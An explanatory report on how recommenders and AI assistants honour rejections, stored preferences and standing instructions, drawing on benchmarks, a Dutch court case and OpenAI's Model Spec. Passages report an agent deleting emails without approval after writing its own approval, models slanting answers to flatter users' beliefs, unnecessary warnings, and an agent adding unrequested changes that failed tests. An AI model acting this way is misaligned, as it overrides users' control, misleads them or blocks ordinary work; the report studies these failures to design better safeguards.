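Recommenders get far less information from rejections than from viewing. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Only about 29% of users in the sample ever clicked "Do not recommend" or "Report". Of those who did, 60% rejected fewer than one in a thousand of the videos they saw.

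Part of the reason is that the buttons are hard to find. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of American YouTube users didn't know that "Not interested" existed. On TikTok, users have to open the share menu or press and hold the video. Mozilla's one-click button roughly doubled feedback. Among volunteers who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rate rose from 23 to 50 items per 1,000 videos watched.

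Viewing habits can't easily show which videos people reject. On Kuaishou, people watched about as much of the videos they rejected as of the ones they didn't, so a system that measures only viewing would often count a rejected video as a success.

A "Not interested" click doesn't show how much the user wants to exclude. Suppose a user clicks it on a video about a footballer's divorce. They may be tired of the footballer, of celebrity gossip or of the channel, or they may have already watched the video. If one button covers both "Dislike" and "Not interested", the user may instead like the subject but think the video was bad.

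Unclear scope doesn't explain every failure. Kuaishou showed about 8% of its users in the analysis a video they had already rejected. Those users surely meant the click to apply to at least that video, and a list of rejected videos would have been enough to keep it out.

### A penalty and a filter

Large recommenders commonly choose items in two stages. A retrieval stage picks a few hundred candidates from a huge collection, and a ranking stage scores them and shows the best. If a rejection only lowers a video's score, the video can still be shown if it scores well enough otherwise.

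Suppose a user has clicked "Not interested" on several true-crime videos. The system predicts how many minutes they would watch each candidate and subtracts a penalty for similarity to the rejected videos:

score = predicted minutes − λ × similarity

The weight λ sets how much a rejection counts. With λ at 4 and invented numbers, the ranking looks like this:

| Candidate | Predicted minutes | Similarity to rejected videos | Score |
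|---|---|---|---|
| New true-crime documentary | 9.0 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| Cookery lesson | 5.0 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| Football highlights | 4.5 | 0.00 | 4.5 |
| Interview with a crime novelist | 4.8 | 0.50 | 2.8 |

The penalty cuts the documentary's score by 40%, but the documentary still ranks first. The user sees true crime at the top of the page and concludes that the button does nothing.

Mozilla suggested that YouTube could treat feedback as the most important signal, above watch time. In this example, raising λ to 5 puts the cookery lesson first with 4.75 and ties the documentary with the football at 4.5. But a high enough prediction can overcome a penalty of any size. Another true-crime video with the same similarity and a prediction of 12 minutes would score 7.5 and rank first.

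A filter instead removes every candidate whose similarity is above a limit, say 0.8, before the ranking starts. The documentary stays excluded even if the system later predicts that the user would watch it for an hour. An external check on an assistant likewise blocks a forbidden action, however useful the model predicts it would be.

The filter makes the question of scope harder to avoid. A limit of 0.8 keeps the novelist's interview, while a limit of 0.4 removes it, although the user may have wanted it. A filter also works only if it recognises what it should remove. If the software gives the documentary a similarity of 0.7 because the title doesn't mention a crime, it passes the 0.8 limit with no penalty.

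De Toni and colleagues propose a filter with a mathematical guarantee. It uses past feedback to set its limit so that the expected share of unwanted videos stays below a level the user chooses, and it replaces the videos it removes with ones the user has already watched and not rejected. The guarantee assumes that future data will resemble the past, and it applies only to the average. At a level of 1%, a user who sees ten videos per page could still get one unwanted video every ten pages. That may be good enough for filtering out true crime videos, but a rule about avoiding peanuts needs a stricter guarantee.

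### Training on what not to recommend

Google engineers tried to make a recommender respond to rejections earlier, at the retrieval stage (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023, *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*). They worked on a platform they don't name, probably YouTube, which offers short videos and similar content and has billions of users.

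The model condenses a user's history into a list of numbers, **s**, and represents each item *y* by another list, **v**. The probability of recommending *y* depends on how well the two match, compared with all other items:

*p*(*y* | **s**) = exp(**s** · **v**_y) / Σ exp(**s** · **v**_y′)

The sum covers every item *y*′ in the collection. Such models usually learn only from items that users liked or watched, by making those items more probable. Wang and colleagues added a second term for items that users disliked or skipped:

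*L* = − Σ₊ *r*ᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | **s**ᵢ) − Σ₋ *w*ᵢ log(1 − *p*(*y*ᵢ | **s**ᵢ))

Training minimizes the loss, *L*. The first sum covers items with positive feedback, and the second covers items with negative feedback. The values *r*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ set how much each example counts. The second sum shrinks as the model becomes less likely to recommend a rejected item.

Reusing the first term with a negative weight would be simpler, but the model could then lower its loss without limit by making a rejected item ever less probable. The slope of log *p* is 1/*p*, so the training signal would be a million times as strong at a probability of one in a million as at a probability of one. The slope of −log(1 − *p*) is 1/(1 − *p*), which stays close to 1 when the item is already improbable, so training remains stable.

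In live tests on the platform's homepage, adding dislikes to both the model's input and its training reduced the dislike rate by 2.44% and repeated dislikes of the same creator by 9.6%. Adding dislikes only to the input reduced the dislike rate by 0.34%, too little to distinguish from chance. In a separate test in the platform's full-screen feed, training on skipped videos raised a measure of users' enjoyment by 0.4%.

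These gains are small partly because later stages of the system already handled dislikes. To isolate the retrieval model, Wang and colleagues simulated users who had each seen 50 items. They compared what the model recommended next when the user watched the last item for a long time and when the user did the same but also disliked it:

| How the model used dislikes | Drop in items with similar content | Drop in items by the same creator |
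|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| As input only | 22.7% | 22.8% |
| As input and in training | 60.8% | 64.1% |

The model in the second row received the dislike as input but had not been trained to act on it. Training on rejections greatly reduced this problem, but about two-fifths of similar recommendations remained. Assistants that can recall a preference without using it have a similar problem.

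### A feed setting that didn't last

A Dutch court has ruled on whether a platform may reset a user's choice between sessions. Facebook and Instagram let people choose a feed that isn't based on a profile of their behaviour, such as a chronological one, but switched back to the profiled feed when the user reopened the app or moved to another section. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

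On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice of feed. According to Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that choosing the other feed takes a deliberate action, so it is implausible that users mean to undo that choice when they merely move between sections. The court also found that having to choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. According to a parliamentary document on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, the court held that the platform must keep the choice until the user changes it.

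Meta had told the court that the changes would be radical and take six to twelve months. It introduced them for most users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

Meta also appealed, but it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law and said it would pursue them in separate proceedings. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from 5 to 10 million euros. Bits of Freedom reported in May 2026 that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. At the end of July, Fabbri still described the Supreme Court's ruling as pending.

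The order is a provisional measure about one setting on two platforms. It doesn't require YouTube to treat "Not interested" as permanent, and it doesn't cover what assistants remember. But the court's distinction between using a service and withdrawing a choice would be useful in both cases.

### From feeds to assistants

An assistant that automatically learns about its user could make the mistake the Dutch court objected to. Suppose a user who has ruled out peanuts asks once for a satay recipe for a colleague's party. Memory software that updates itself from conversations might record that the user now likes peanut sauce and weaken the rule, much as TikTok's feed brings back a subject after the user watches it again. To avoid this, the software would have to keep the user's instructions separate from what it infers from their behaviour.

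A rule in an assistant's prompt also works more like a penalty than a filter, because it makes a forbidden word or action less likely without ruling it out. This is probably why ChatGPT kept using em dashes after users told it not to.

But most assistants don't rank their answers by how long they expect the user to watch, so a rule about peanuts isn't weighed against a prediction that the user would spend a long time on a peanut recipe. YouTube's worry about echo chambers hardly applies either, since leaving out peanut recipes doesn't keep the user from seeing opposing views.

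The scope of an instruction should also be easier to settle with an assistant. A YouTube user can only choose among a few buttons, but someone talking to an assistant can say "no peanuts in anything I'm going to eat, but recipes for other people are fine". If they say only "never suggest peanuts", the assistant can ask whether that includes peanut oil.

The audits' percentages don't predict how often an assistant will follow a rule. The 88% for "Not interested" came after as many as forty clicks on the same subject, whereas a user who tells an assistant about an allergy expects to say it only once.

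## Stored preferences applied where they do not belong

An assistant that applied every stored preference to every task would also fail its user. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they like jokes and emojis, and later asks it to write to a court clerk for more time to file a document. A funny letter would match the stored preference, but it could annoy the clerk, and the user might not get the extension. The user wanted jokes in their own chats but didn't think to exclude letters to a court.

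Restraint matters for more than tone, because a stored detail can also embarrass the user in front of other people. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's rules for its models, in which a user has told the assistant that she is pregnant and the assistant must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. As a memory store grows, a smaller share of it is relevant to any one request, so the assistant should usually leave most stored items unused.

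### Jokes for the bank and the tax office

The court letter comes from *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can tell when a preference fits. They invented ten users, each with about 152 stored statements. Five of these were preferences about writing: a role for the assistant to play, a format, a tone, a habit such as using emojis, and a nickname. For each user, the models wrote to 39 kinds of recipient, including a tax official, a landlord's screening company and a loan officer.

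Three annotators, all of them authors of the paper, decided which preferences suited which letters, and the benchmark includes only the cases on which they agreed. Bold type is fine in a letter to the tax office, for example, but humour isn't. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suited a letter and 3.3 didn't. Yoon and colleagues report two rates:

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied / all unsuitable preferences

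appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied / all suitable preferences

| Model | Misapplication rate | Appropriate application rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 85% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 87% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 60% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 69% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 88% |
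| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 50% |

Gemini applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. In one failure, a model writing to a screening company in the voice of a comedian called the user's rental history "as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention". In another, a model signed a letter to an insurance agent "Rambo". Gemini's letters were also less effective when it had the preferences, scoring 3.7 out of 5 for completeness instead of 4.9, while GPT-5.2's were no less effective.

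Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which follow preferences more also over-apply them more, but the correlation between the two rates depends almost entirely on one of the ten models, Mistral 7B, a small model that applied few preferences of any kind. The correlation is 0.49 with Mistral 7B and 0.07 without it. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.2 applied suitable preferences about equally often, yet their misapplication rates range from 41% to 86%.

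Comparing a model with itself gives better evidence for the conclusion. Turning on reasoning raised both rates in the two model families that Yoon and colleagues tested. They suggest that a reasoning model treats each preference as a task to complete, without checking whether it fits.

Adding an instruction to apply only the preferences that suited the task reduced Gemini's misapplication rate from 86% to 13%, Claude's from 53% to 14%, GPT-5.2's from 41% to 22% and DeepSeek's from 61% to 41%. Their appropriate application rates fell by only 1 to 4 percentage points. The models could therefore often filter out unsuitable preferences, but did so less often without being told to. The wording of the stored preferences may also have contributed to the misapplication, because "prefers a humorous tone" doesn't specify whether it covers letters that the assistant writes in the user's name.

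### Memories that leak into other subjects

*PersistBench* tests two other ways in which memory can make an answer worse. In 200 cases, the store contains details from one part of the user's life that are irrelevant to a question about another. When such a detail distorts the answer, Pulipaka and colleagues call this cross-domain leakage. In another 200 cases, the store contains a user's belief or self-image, and the question calls for a neutral answer. The model fails if it slants the answer to agree with the user. A further 100 cases require a stored memory, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring the store.

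The table shows failure rates for eight of the 18 models:

| Model | Leakage | Agreement with the user's beliefs | Helpful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 83.5% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
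| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 91% | 100% | 12% |

The median failure rates across the 18 models were 53% for leakage and about 98% for agreement. These rates do not estimate how often the failures happen in daily use, because Pulipaka and colleagues ran an automated search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that also made other models fail. They also gave each model three tries at each leakage and agreement case and counted a failure if any answer was bad. A model with a 53% leakage rate could therefore have leaked in as few as 18% of its individual answers.

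The memories caused many of the failures. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between the leakage cases, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level.

Models that make fewer of these errors tend to miss more helpful memories, but the relationship is weak. The correlation between the two failure rates was −0.38 for leakage and −0.25 for agreement, whereas a strict trade-off would put it close to −1. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 had similarly low leakage rates, but GPT-4o missed or only partly used more than half of the helpful memories, compared with only 2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

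A crude filter creates a strict trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a limit. As they raised the limit from 0 to 0.6, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and agreement from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having a language model choose the memories had smaller effects. It reduced leakage to 31% and raised failures to use a helpful memory from 19% to 27%, but hardly affected agreement.

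Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, still had some difficulty setting preferences aside in the *PairPref* tests.

### When a stored instruction meets a new request

OpenAI sets out how its models should handle such conflicts in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants them to behave. Every principle and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should give priority to the higher one, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) lists the five levels in the version of 29 October 2026:

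| Level | Who or what can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | No instruction in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI only |
| Developer | The company that builds a product on the model |
| User | The user, by an explicit instruction |
| Guideline | The context, if it makes the user's wishes clear enough |

These levels don't settle a conflict between "never suggest peanuts" and tonight's request for a Thai dish, since both come from the same user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, describes the tie-breakers used then. Within a level, an explicit instruction beat an implicit one, then a later instruction beat an earlier one. The peanut rule would therefore beat "a Thai dish", which only hints at peanuts, but lose to "pad thai with plenty of peanuts", which is also explicit and came later.

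The October 2026 version adds a section on memory and other context. OpenAI wants the model to carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves. But the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available" (quoted by KIberblick). It should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. It also has to distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher authority.

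The last rule protects standing instructions as long as the memory store records which statements the user made. An entry that reads only "avoids peanuts" doesn't show whether the user gave an order or the software detected a pattern.

OpenAI treats agreement with the user's beliefs similarly. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user can explicitly ask the model to argue from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like to hear.

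In one of the Spec's examples, a user gives the model something very close to a standing instruction, asking it not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later tells it to order a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model places the order without using the earlier request, or if it gives that request too much weight and flatly refuses. The right response is to ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

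The user made the rule about sweets for the moment when they would ask for cake, so the rule would be useless if later instructions always overrode earlier ones, but always enforcing the earlier one would mean overruling an adult about dessert. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the principle behind this, that the model must not treat its prediction of what a user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. That criticism is fair for the example of the pregnant user and her colleagues, but the lava cake example is harder, and OpenAI gives a definite answer to it.

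Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec, which sets out principles and rules of action, with the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which emphasises character and virtue. This approach presumably leaves more of these conflicts to Claude's judgement. Claude Code is an exception because it tells the model to follow CLAUDE.md exactly, which may be one reason the agent obeyed outdated rule files.

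The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### Exceptions and changes of mind

A request that conflicts with a stored rule can mean several things, and they call for different treatment of both the answer and the rule:

| Stored rule | New request | Likely meaning | What to do now | What to do with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
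| No em dashes | "Write a poem in the style of Emily Dickinson" | An exception, since Dickinson's poems are full of dashes | Use dashes | Keep it |
| No em dashes | "You can use em dashes again" | A change of mind | Use dashes | Delete it |
| Never suggest peanuts | "Give me the classic pad thai recipe" | Unclear, and the user may not have thought of the peanuts | Leave them out and mention it | Keep it |

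Software can mistake an exception for a change of mind. If a user who has banned dashes allows them in one poem and the software deletes the rule, the user can't see the damage at the time because the poem comes out as they wanted, but dashes return in the next email. In the opposite mistake, the assistant keeps enforcing a rule the user has lifted.

The pad thai request is different because the user may not want to break the rule. They may have forgotten what goes into the dish, and a limit that protects their health should still apply.

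How sure the assistant should be before it drops a rule depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the user really means to set the rule aside, *D* the cost of dropping it wrongly and *A* the cost of the interruption if the assistant asks. Asking is better than dropping the rule when

(1 − *p*) × *D* > *A*

Suppose an unwanted em dash does 1 unit of harm, asking the user a question does 0.5, and serving peanuts to someone with an allergy does 1,000. The assistant can then drop the em dash rule without asking if it is more than 50% sure that the user wants this, but it would have to be more than 99.95% sure to drop the peanut rule. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give an allergy and a style preference different defaults. The assistant can guess whether the user still wants the em dash rule, but it should keep an allergy rule until the user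 clearly lifts it.

To apply those defaults, the assistant has to know which kind of rule it has. "Never suggest peanuts" could come from an allergy or a mere dislike, and the stored rule may not include the reason. Asking the user works only if someone is there to answer, so, as Yoon and colleagues point out, it doesn't suit agents that run unattended. Such an agent would have to follow the peanut rule and report afterwards that it had done so.

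### How much of the failure is caution

Some failures to act on a memory are deliberate. To protect privacy, Anthropic and Google limit what their assistants do with health topics. These limits also apply to allergies, where failing to act on a memory is most dangerous to the user.

The model's caution seems to explain much less. In most of the failures Feng and colleagues examined, the model acted on the preference once they put it in the prompt. A model that was ignoring the preference on purpose should have kept ignoring it, although a bare statement of the preference may have looked like a hint to use it.

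The *BenchPreS* results also suggest that caution need not greatly reduce appropriate use of preferences, since the added instruction lowered misapplication by up to 74 points and appropriate use by at most 4. GPT-5.2, the most restrained model in that comparison apart from Mistral, still gave unnecessary warnings in more than half of TriggerBench's negative cases.

GPT-5.2's results in *PersistBench* look more like real caution. It leaked the least of all 18 models but failed to use a helpful memory fully, or at all, in 23% of cases, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5. But caution can't explain why ChatGPT used banned em dashes or why an agent deleted emails without approval, because following the rule was the cautious choice in both cases.

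## Designing a standing instruction that holds

An assistant can lose a standing instruction at any of the five stages between the user's words and its answer, so a design needs remedies at several of them. Nobody has tested a complete design. Experiments support some parts, mostly for errands and coding rules, and the rest are inferred from the failures described so far.

### A record for the peanut rule

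Instead of saving only "avoids peanuts", memory software could keep a fuller record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User's words | "I'm allergic to peanuts, so never suggest them in anything I'm going to eat." |
| Rule | If a dish may contain peanuts, leave them out or suggest another dish. |
| Scope | Food that the user will eat |
| Triggers | Asking for a recipe, dish or snack; choosing a restaurant; planning a party or a trip; Thai or Indonesian food |
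| Exceptions | Food that is only for other people |
| Date | 3 March 2026, stated by the user |
| Expiry | None, until the user withdraws it |
| Importance | High (health) |

Suppose the user now asks, "Recommend a Thai dish for tonight."

1. The software compares the request with the triggers. "Dish" and "Thai" both match, so it selects the rule even though the request doesn't mention peanuts.
2. It confirms that the rule hasn't expired and places it directly after the request, with its scope and exceptions.
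3. The model sees no sign that the dish is for somebody else, so it applies the rule. It suggests pad thai without peanuts and mentions that it has left them out.
4. Before the user sees the answer, a program searches the ingredient list for words such as "peanut" and "groundnut". If it finds one, the model has to revise the recipe.

If the user had asked for a dish to take to a colleague, the exception might have applied, and the assistant could have asked who would eat it.

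The evidence is stronger for some of these fields than for others. Keeping the user's words preserves conditions that memory software often drops when it shortens text. The if-then wording comes from research on people, and nobody has shown that it helps models. A user who doesn't want the assistant to store health information could mark the instruction as highly important without mentioning the allergy.

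The best evidence for structured records comes from the errands in PM-Bench. Zhao and Wu allow only three changes to a saved errand: a new trigger, a new action or a cancellation. With these records, DeepSeek-Chat missed 22% of the errands affected by such changes, down from 56%. It missed none of the errands from earlier days, down from 57%. The percentages are consistent with totals of only nine and seven errands, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

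Unlike an errand, a standing instruction also continues to apply after it has been used once. Zhao and Wu's software marks an errand as done once the agent has carried it out, so a peanut rule stored this way would protect the user for only one meal. Bei and colleagues' system also records whether an intention applies once or recurs, and it keeps a recurring one active until the user withdraws it.

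Software can keep a record of a rule after the rule ends. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a system that archives outdated entries but leaves them out of the text the model reads, unless the user asks about the past. If the user had ruled out peanuts only during their brother's visit, the assistant could stop applying the rule afterwards and still answer a question about it.

### Finding the rule by its triggers

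The triggers work only if software predicts in advance which situations will matter. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a colleague's serious seafood allergy and a month later asks where to take the team for dinner. When the T-Mem system saves a conversation, a language model writes down future situations in which the conversation could be useful. A later search compares the request with these situations as well as with the conversation itself.

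T-Mem got 74.8% of the LoCoMo-Plus cases right, compared with 21% for GPT-4o when given the whole history. Accuracy fell to 62.3% without the predicted situations, and to 52.6% when Guo and colleagues also removed structured descriptions of each scene. T-Mem also writes triggers for single facts, which the peanut rule would need, but removing those lowered accuracy by only 0.25 points. The benchmark's clues are hidden in short dialogues, so it can't be used to judge whether triggers for single facts work.

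In *ProMemAgent*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) tested triggers for single facts more directly. Their agent is meant to follow a person's day through smart glasses and phone notifications. For each fact the agent notes, a model writes cues for recalling it later, which can be situations or times. If the user has run out of oat milk, for example, the cue could be passing a grocery shop. At each new moment, the agent retrieves ten past events, two by similarity and eight by their cues.

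In a benchmark with 200 events in each timeline, ProMemAgent found the event behind 81% of the intentions that had become relevant, while embedding similarity search found 21%. ProMemAgent's figure fell to 47% without the situation cues and to 67% without the time cues. For direct questions about the past, removing similarity search reduced the share of answers found from 98% to 70%, so a memory system needs both cues and similarity search.

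Once a trigger matches, the software also has to make sure that the rule reaches the model. Groff keeps a ledger of the user's commitments and raises the score of a linked memory when its trigger occurs:

score = similarity × (1 + *W*)

With *W* set to 0.3, the right memory reached the top five in 21 of 22 hard cases. Similarity alone had found it in none of them. Groff supplied the correct links, so a real system would probably do worse. A simple program for recognising triggers missed 3 of the 16 triggers that someone had reworded at Groff's request.

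A boost can also be too small. In the earlier invented example, the peanut rule had a similarity of 0.22 to a dinner request, and the third-ranked item had 0.41. With *W* at 0.3, the rule's score rises only to 0.29, and it would enter the top three only if *W* exceeded 0.86. Groff also tried including every triggered memory regardless of score, which found all 22. That is safer for an allergy, because other memories can't outrank the rule.

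Groff argues that importance should affect how memories rank but never which ones the software deletes. He cites research in which systems that kept the most useful memories tended to lose constraints. A rule about an allergy, for example, may still matter after months without use.

Predicted triggers can be fairly broad if they control only what the model reads, because the model can still disregard the rule if it doesn't apply. A wrong guess does more harm when the trigger starts an action, such as sending a message. Bei and colleagues' system therefore leaves the condition blank if the user hasn't given enough evidence for one.

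### Keeping important rules in view

The system can include the most important rules in every session, so it needn't rely on triggers for them. In TriggerBench, a visible block of memory helped models with time commitments but also led to more false alarms.

A short saved text can be enough. Pedada, Dhavala and Patil (2026), in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, tested whether an agent would follow formatting requirements from an earlier session that the user didn't repeat:

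| What the agent received | Tasks completed | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 of 12 | 3,800 |
| A compact saved specification | 12 of 12 | 3,900 |
| The full earlier conversation | 8 of 12 | 7,700 |

The difference between 12 and 8 could be due to chance, but the specification used half as many tokens.

Fifty rules of twenty tokens each would take up 1,000 tokens, a thousandth of Gemini 3's context window. The bigger problem is that models follow rules less reliably as the list grows. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that compliance dropped distinctly in nearly all the models it tested once a prompt had more than 15 constraints. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment by Eliav in which, with 80 rules, almost every answer from each of five models broke at least one. The strongest models may stay reliable with longer lists. In an earlier study described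 in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), their compliance stayed stable up to a certain number of rules and then fell more sharply.

These experiments required the model to follow all the rules in the same answer. Most of a user's rules don't apply to most requests, so a long list of personal rules may do less harm than the experiments suggest.

Rules can also conflict. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) attributes part of the decline to rules that are hard to satisfy together, such as limits on word count, sentence count and words per sentence.

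A single conflict between instructions can hurt even a recent model's performance. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a rule file with instructions to do exactly what the task asked and to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. The tasks didn't ask for any keys. Three agents followed the task. Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, added the keys, and the share of hidden tests it passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict, and the tests reflected his own reading of the rule.

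*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested a possible remedy: a language model rewrites the list once, merging duplicates and noting which rule takes priority in a conflict. The rewrite helps weaker models more than strong ones, perhaps because strong models work out the priorities themselves. An assistant could also check for conflicts whenever the user adds a rule, and ask about any it finds while the user is still there.

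A sensible design would always show the assistant the rules that prevent serious harm and those that apply to every answer, such as a ban on em dashes. Triggers could load the other rules when they are relevant. No experiment has compared this arrangement with the alternatives.

### Reminding the model at the right moment

Reminders near the task and restating a rule after compaction both improved compliance, but neither guaranteed it.

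In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a second model, the memory agent, to decide when to remind the main agent. At regular intervals, the memory agent reads the main agent's recent steps and updates its notes on the task's requirements and failed attempts. It then either adds a short reminder to the main agent's next prompt or adds nothing. Selective reminders worked better than adding one every time or showing the main agent all the notes.

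Bei and colleagues' system also chooses between acting, looking something up and waiting. On PM-Bench, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 from 46% to 73% and cut its false alarms from 46 to 6 over the 80-step week. When the system read recent events instead of the ones linked to each intention, F1 fell by 8 points and false alarms more than doubled. This supports keeping each rule linked to what the user originally said.

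The comparison with other systems is less impressive than it looks, because when this system ran on the Claude models, it also learned from the benchmark's scoring after each simulated day. With GPT-4o, the system ran PM-Bench without that feedback and scored 70.1%, against 69.1% for the memory agent from Wu and colleagues.

### Checks outside the model

For some rules, an external check can test or block an action without relying on the model to remember anything. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converts coding agents' rule files into such checks. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own, and a coding agent then writes a program to enforce it. For the rule "NEVER use npm run compile", a small program blocks the command and gives the agent an alternative. Other programs inspect the code the agent writes.

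Sharma tested this with GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, using rule files generated from the projects' existing guidelines:

| How the agent received the rules | Final changes without a violation | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| In the prompt, with comments from an AI critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| With external checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The gap between 67.0% and 88.3% probably overstates the benefit. Sharma used the checks to score all three groups, but only the third group had seen the checks' results and had up to five rounds to correct its work. The checks also make mistakes. Human reviewers judged 82.8% of 384 violations flagged in the projects' existing code to be genuine. Some of the prompt-only group's violations may therefore be false positives that an agent could avoid only by seeing the checks.

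The evidence is better for forbidden actions. The remaining violations in the third group all concerned how the agent had written the code, and none involved a prohibited command.

The low figure for the AI critic is doubtful. Sharma reports the same 151 clean changes, with the same average of 1.01 violations, when the critic, rather than the checks, scored this group. Two different methods are unlikely to agree exactly, so one set of figures may be a mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a model can usefully check a draft against the user's rules.

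Software can enforce a rule if it can observe everything the rule depends on:

| Rule | What software can check | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Do not delete without approval | Whether the user approved this deletion | Whether the user looked carefully before approving |
| No em dashes | Whether the character appears | Whether a quotation should keep it |
| Never suggest peanuts | Whether the ingredients mention peanuts | Whether a restaurant's sauce contains them |
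| Be tactful | Very little | Whether the message would hurt this reader |

ContextCov uses a language model to check rules that need judgement, but the model can only issue a warning because it may be wrong. Where a checkable rule is ambiguous, ContextCov applies the strict reading. For example, "Use pnpm" blocks three rival tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. A strict reading makes sense for an instruction about an allergy but could be a nuisance for one about a preference.

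An approval rule works only if the approval also comes from outside the model, because an agent in the simulated inbox wrote its own approval. The software could show the user a list of emails and allow the agent to delete only those emails after the user presses a button. Dhuri likewise concludes that a rule file works as advice and that a gate outside the model controls what the agent can do.

### Training on people's judgements

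External checks can't cover tact or taste, so there the model itself needs better judgement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* presents a reward model, which scores answers so that later training can favour the better ones. It learned from the study's participants, who chose between an answer that used their memories and one that didn't. The reward model compares the two answers on about a dozen features and estimates which one the person would choose:

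P(person prefers the answer with memories) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

Each *x* is the difference between the answers on one feature, such as length, and each weight *w* reflects how much that feature affected people's choices. The constant *b* is the starting preference, and the function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

On 291 comparisons where people had a clear preference, the model predicted their choice 72.8% of the time. A language model asked to judge directly was right 58.1% of the time, and always choosing the answer without memories would have been right 55.0% of the time. When some participants repeated their clear judgements three days later, they favoured the same answer only 74% of the time, so there may be little room for improvement.

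The reward model gave the most weight to headings and length, followed by relevant memories and justified assumptions about the user. An answer could therefore score well for its layout and still include peanuts. The study asked participants to leave out sensitive information, so its data probably mentions few allergies. It also covers only single answers, and the researchers haven't yet used the reward model to train an assistant. Training for standing instructions would also need a separate penalty for breaking a rule, applied however much people liked the answer.

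### Waiting for better models

Better models might make most of this unnecessary, and some evidence supports that. Zhao and Wu's records raised the F1 of Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a phone, from 4% to 66%, while the larger DeepSeek-Chat gained only 15 points. Wu and colleagues' reminders raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on a test of command-line work by 8.3 points and the stronger Opus 4.6's by 2.4. But Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders, so Sonnet may have gained more partly because its advice came from a better model.

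Stronger models still have trouble staying silent. With the full history in the ProMemAgent tests, GPT-5.4 gave the right help for 77% of the intentions, compared with 67% for ProMemAgent. But it also offered help in 24% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 4% for ProMemAgent. ProMemAgent had an advantage because Xu and colleagues had trained its model on other parts of the same benchmark, although it did almost as well on kinds of situation left out of the training.

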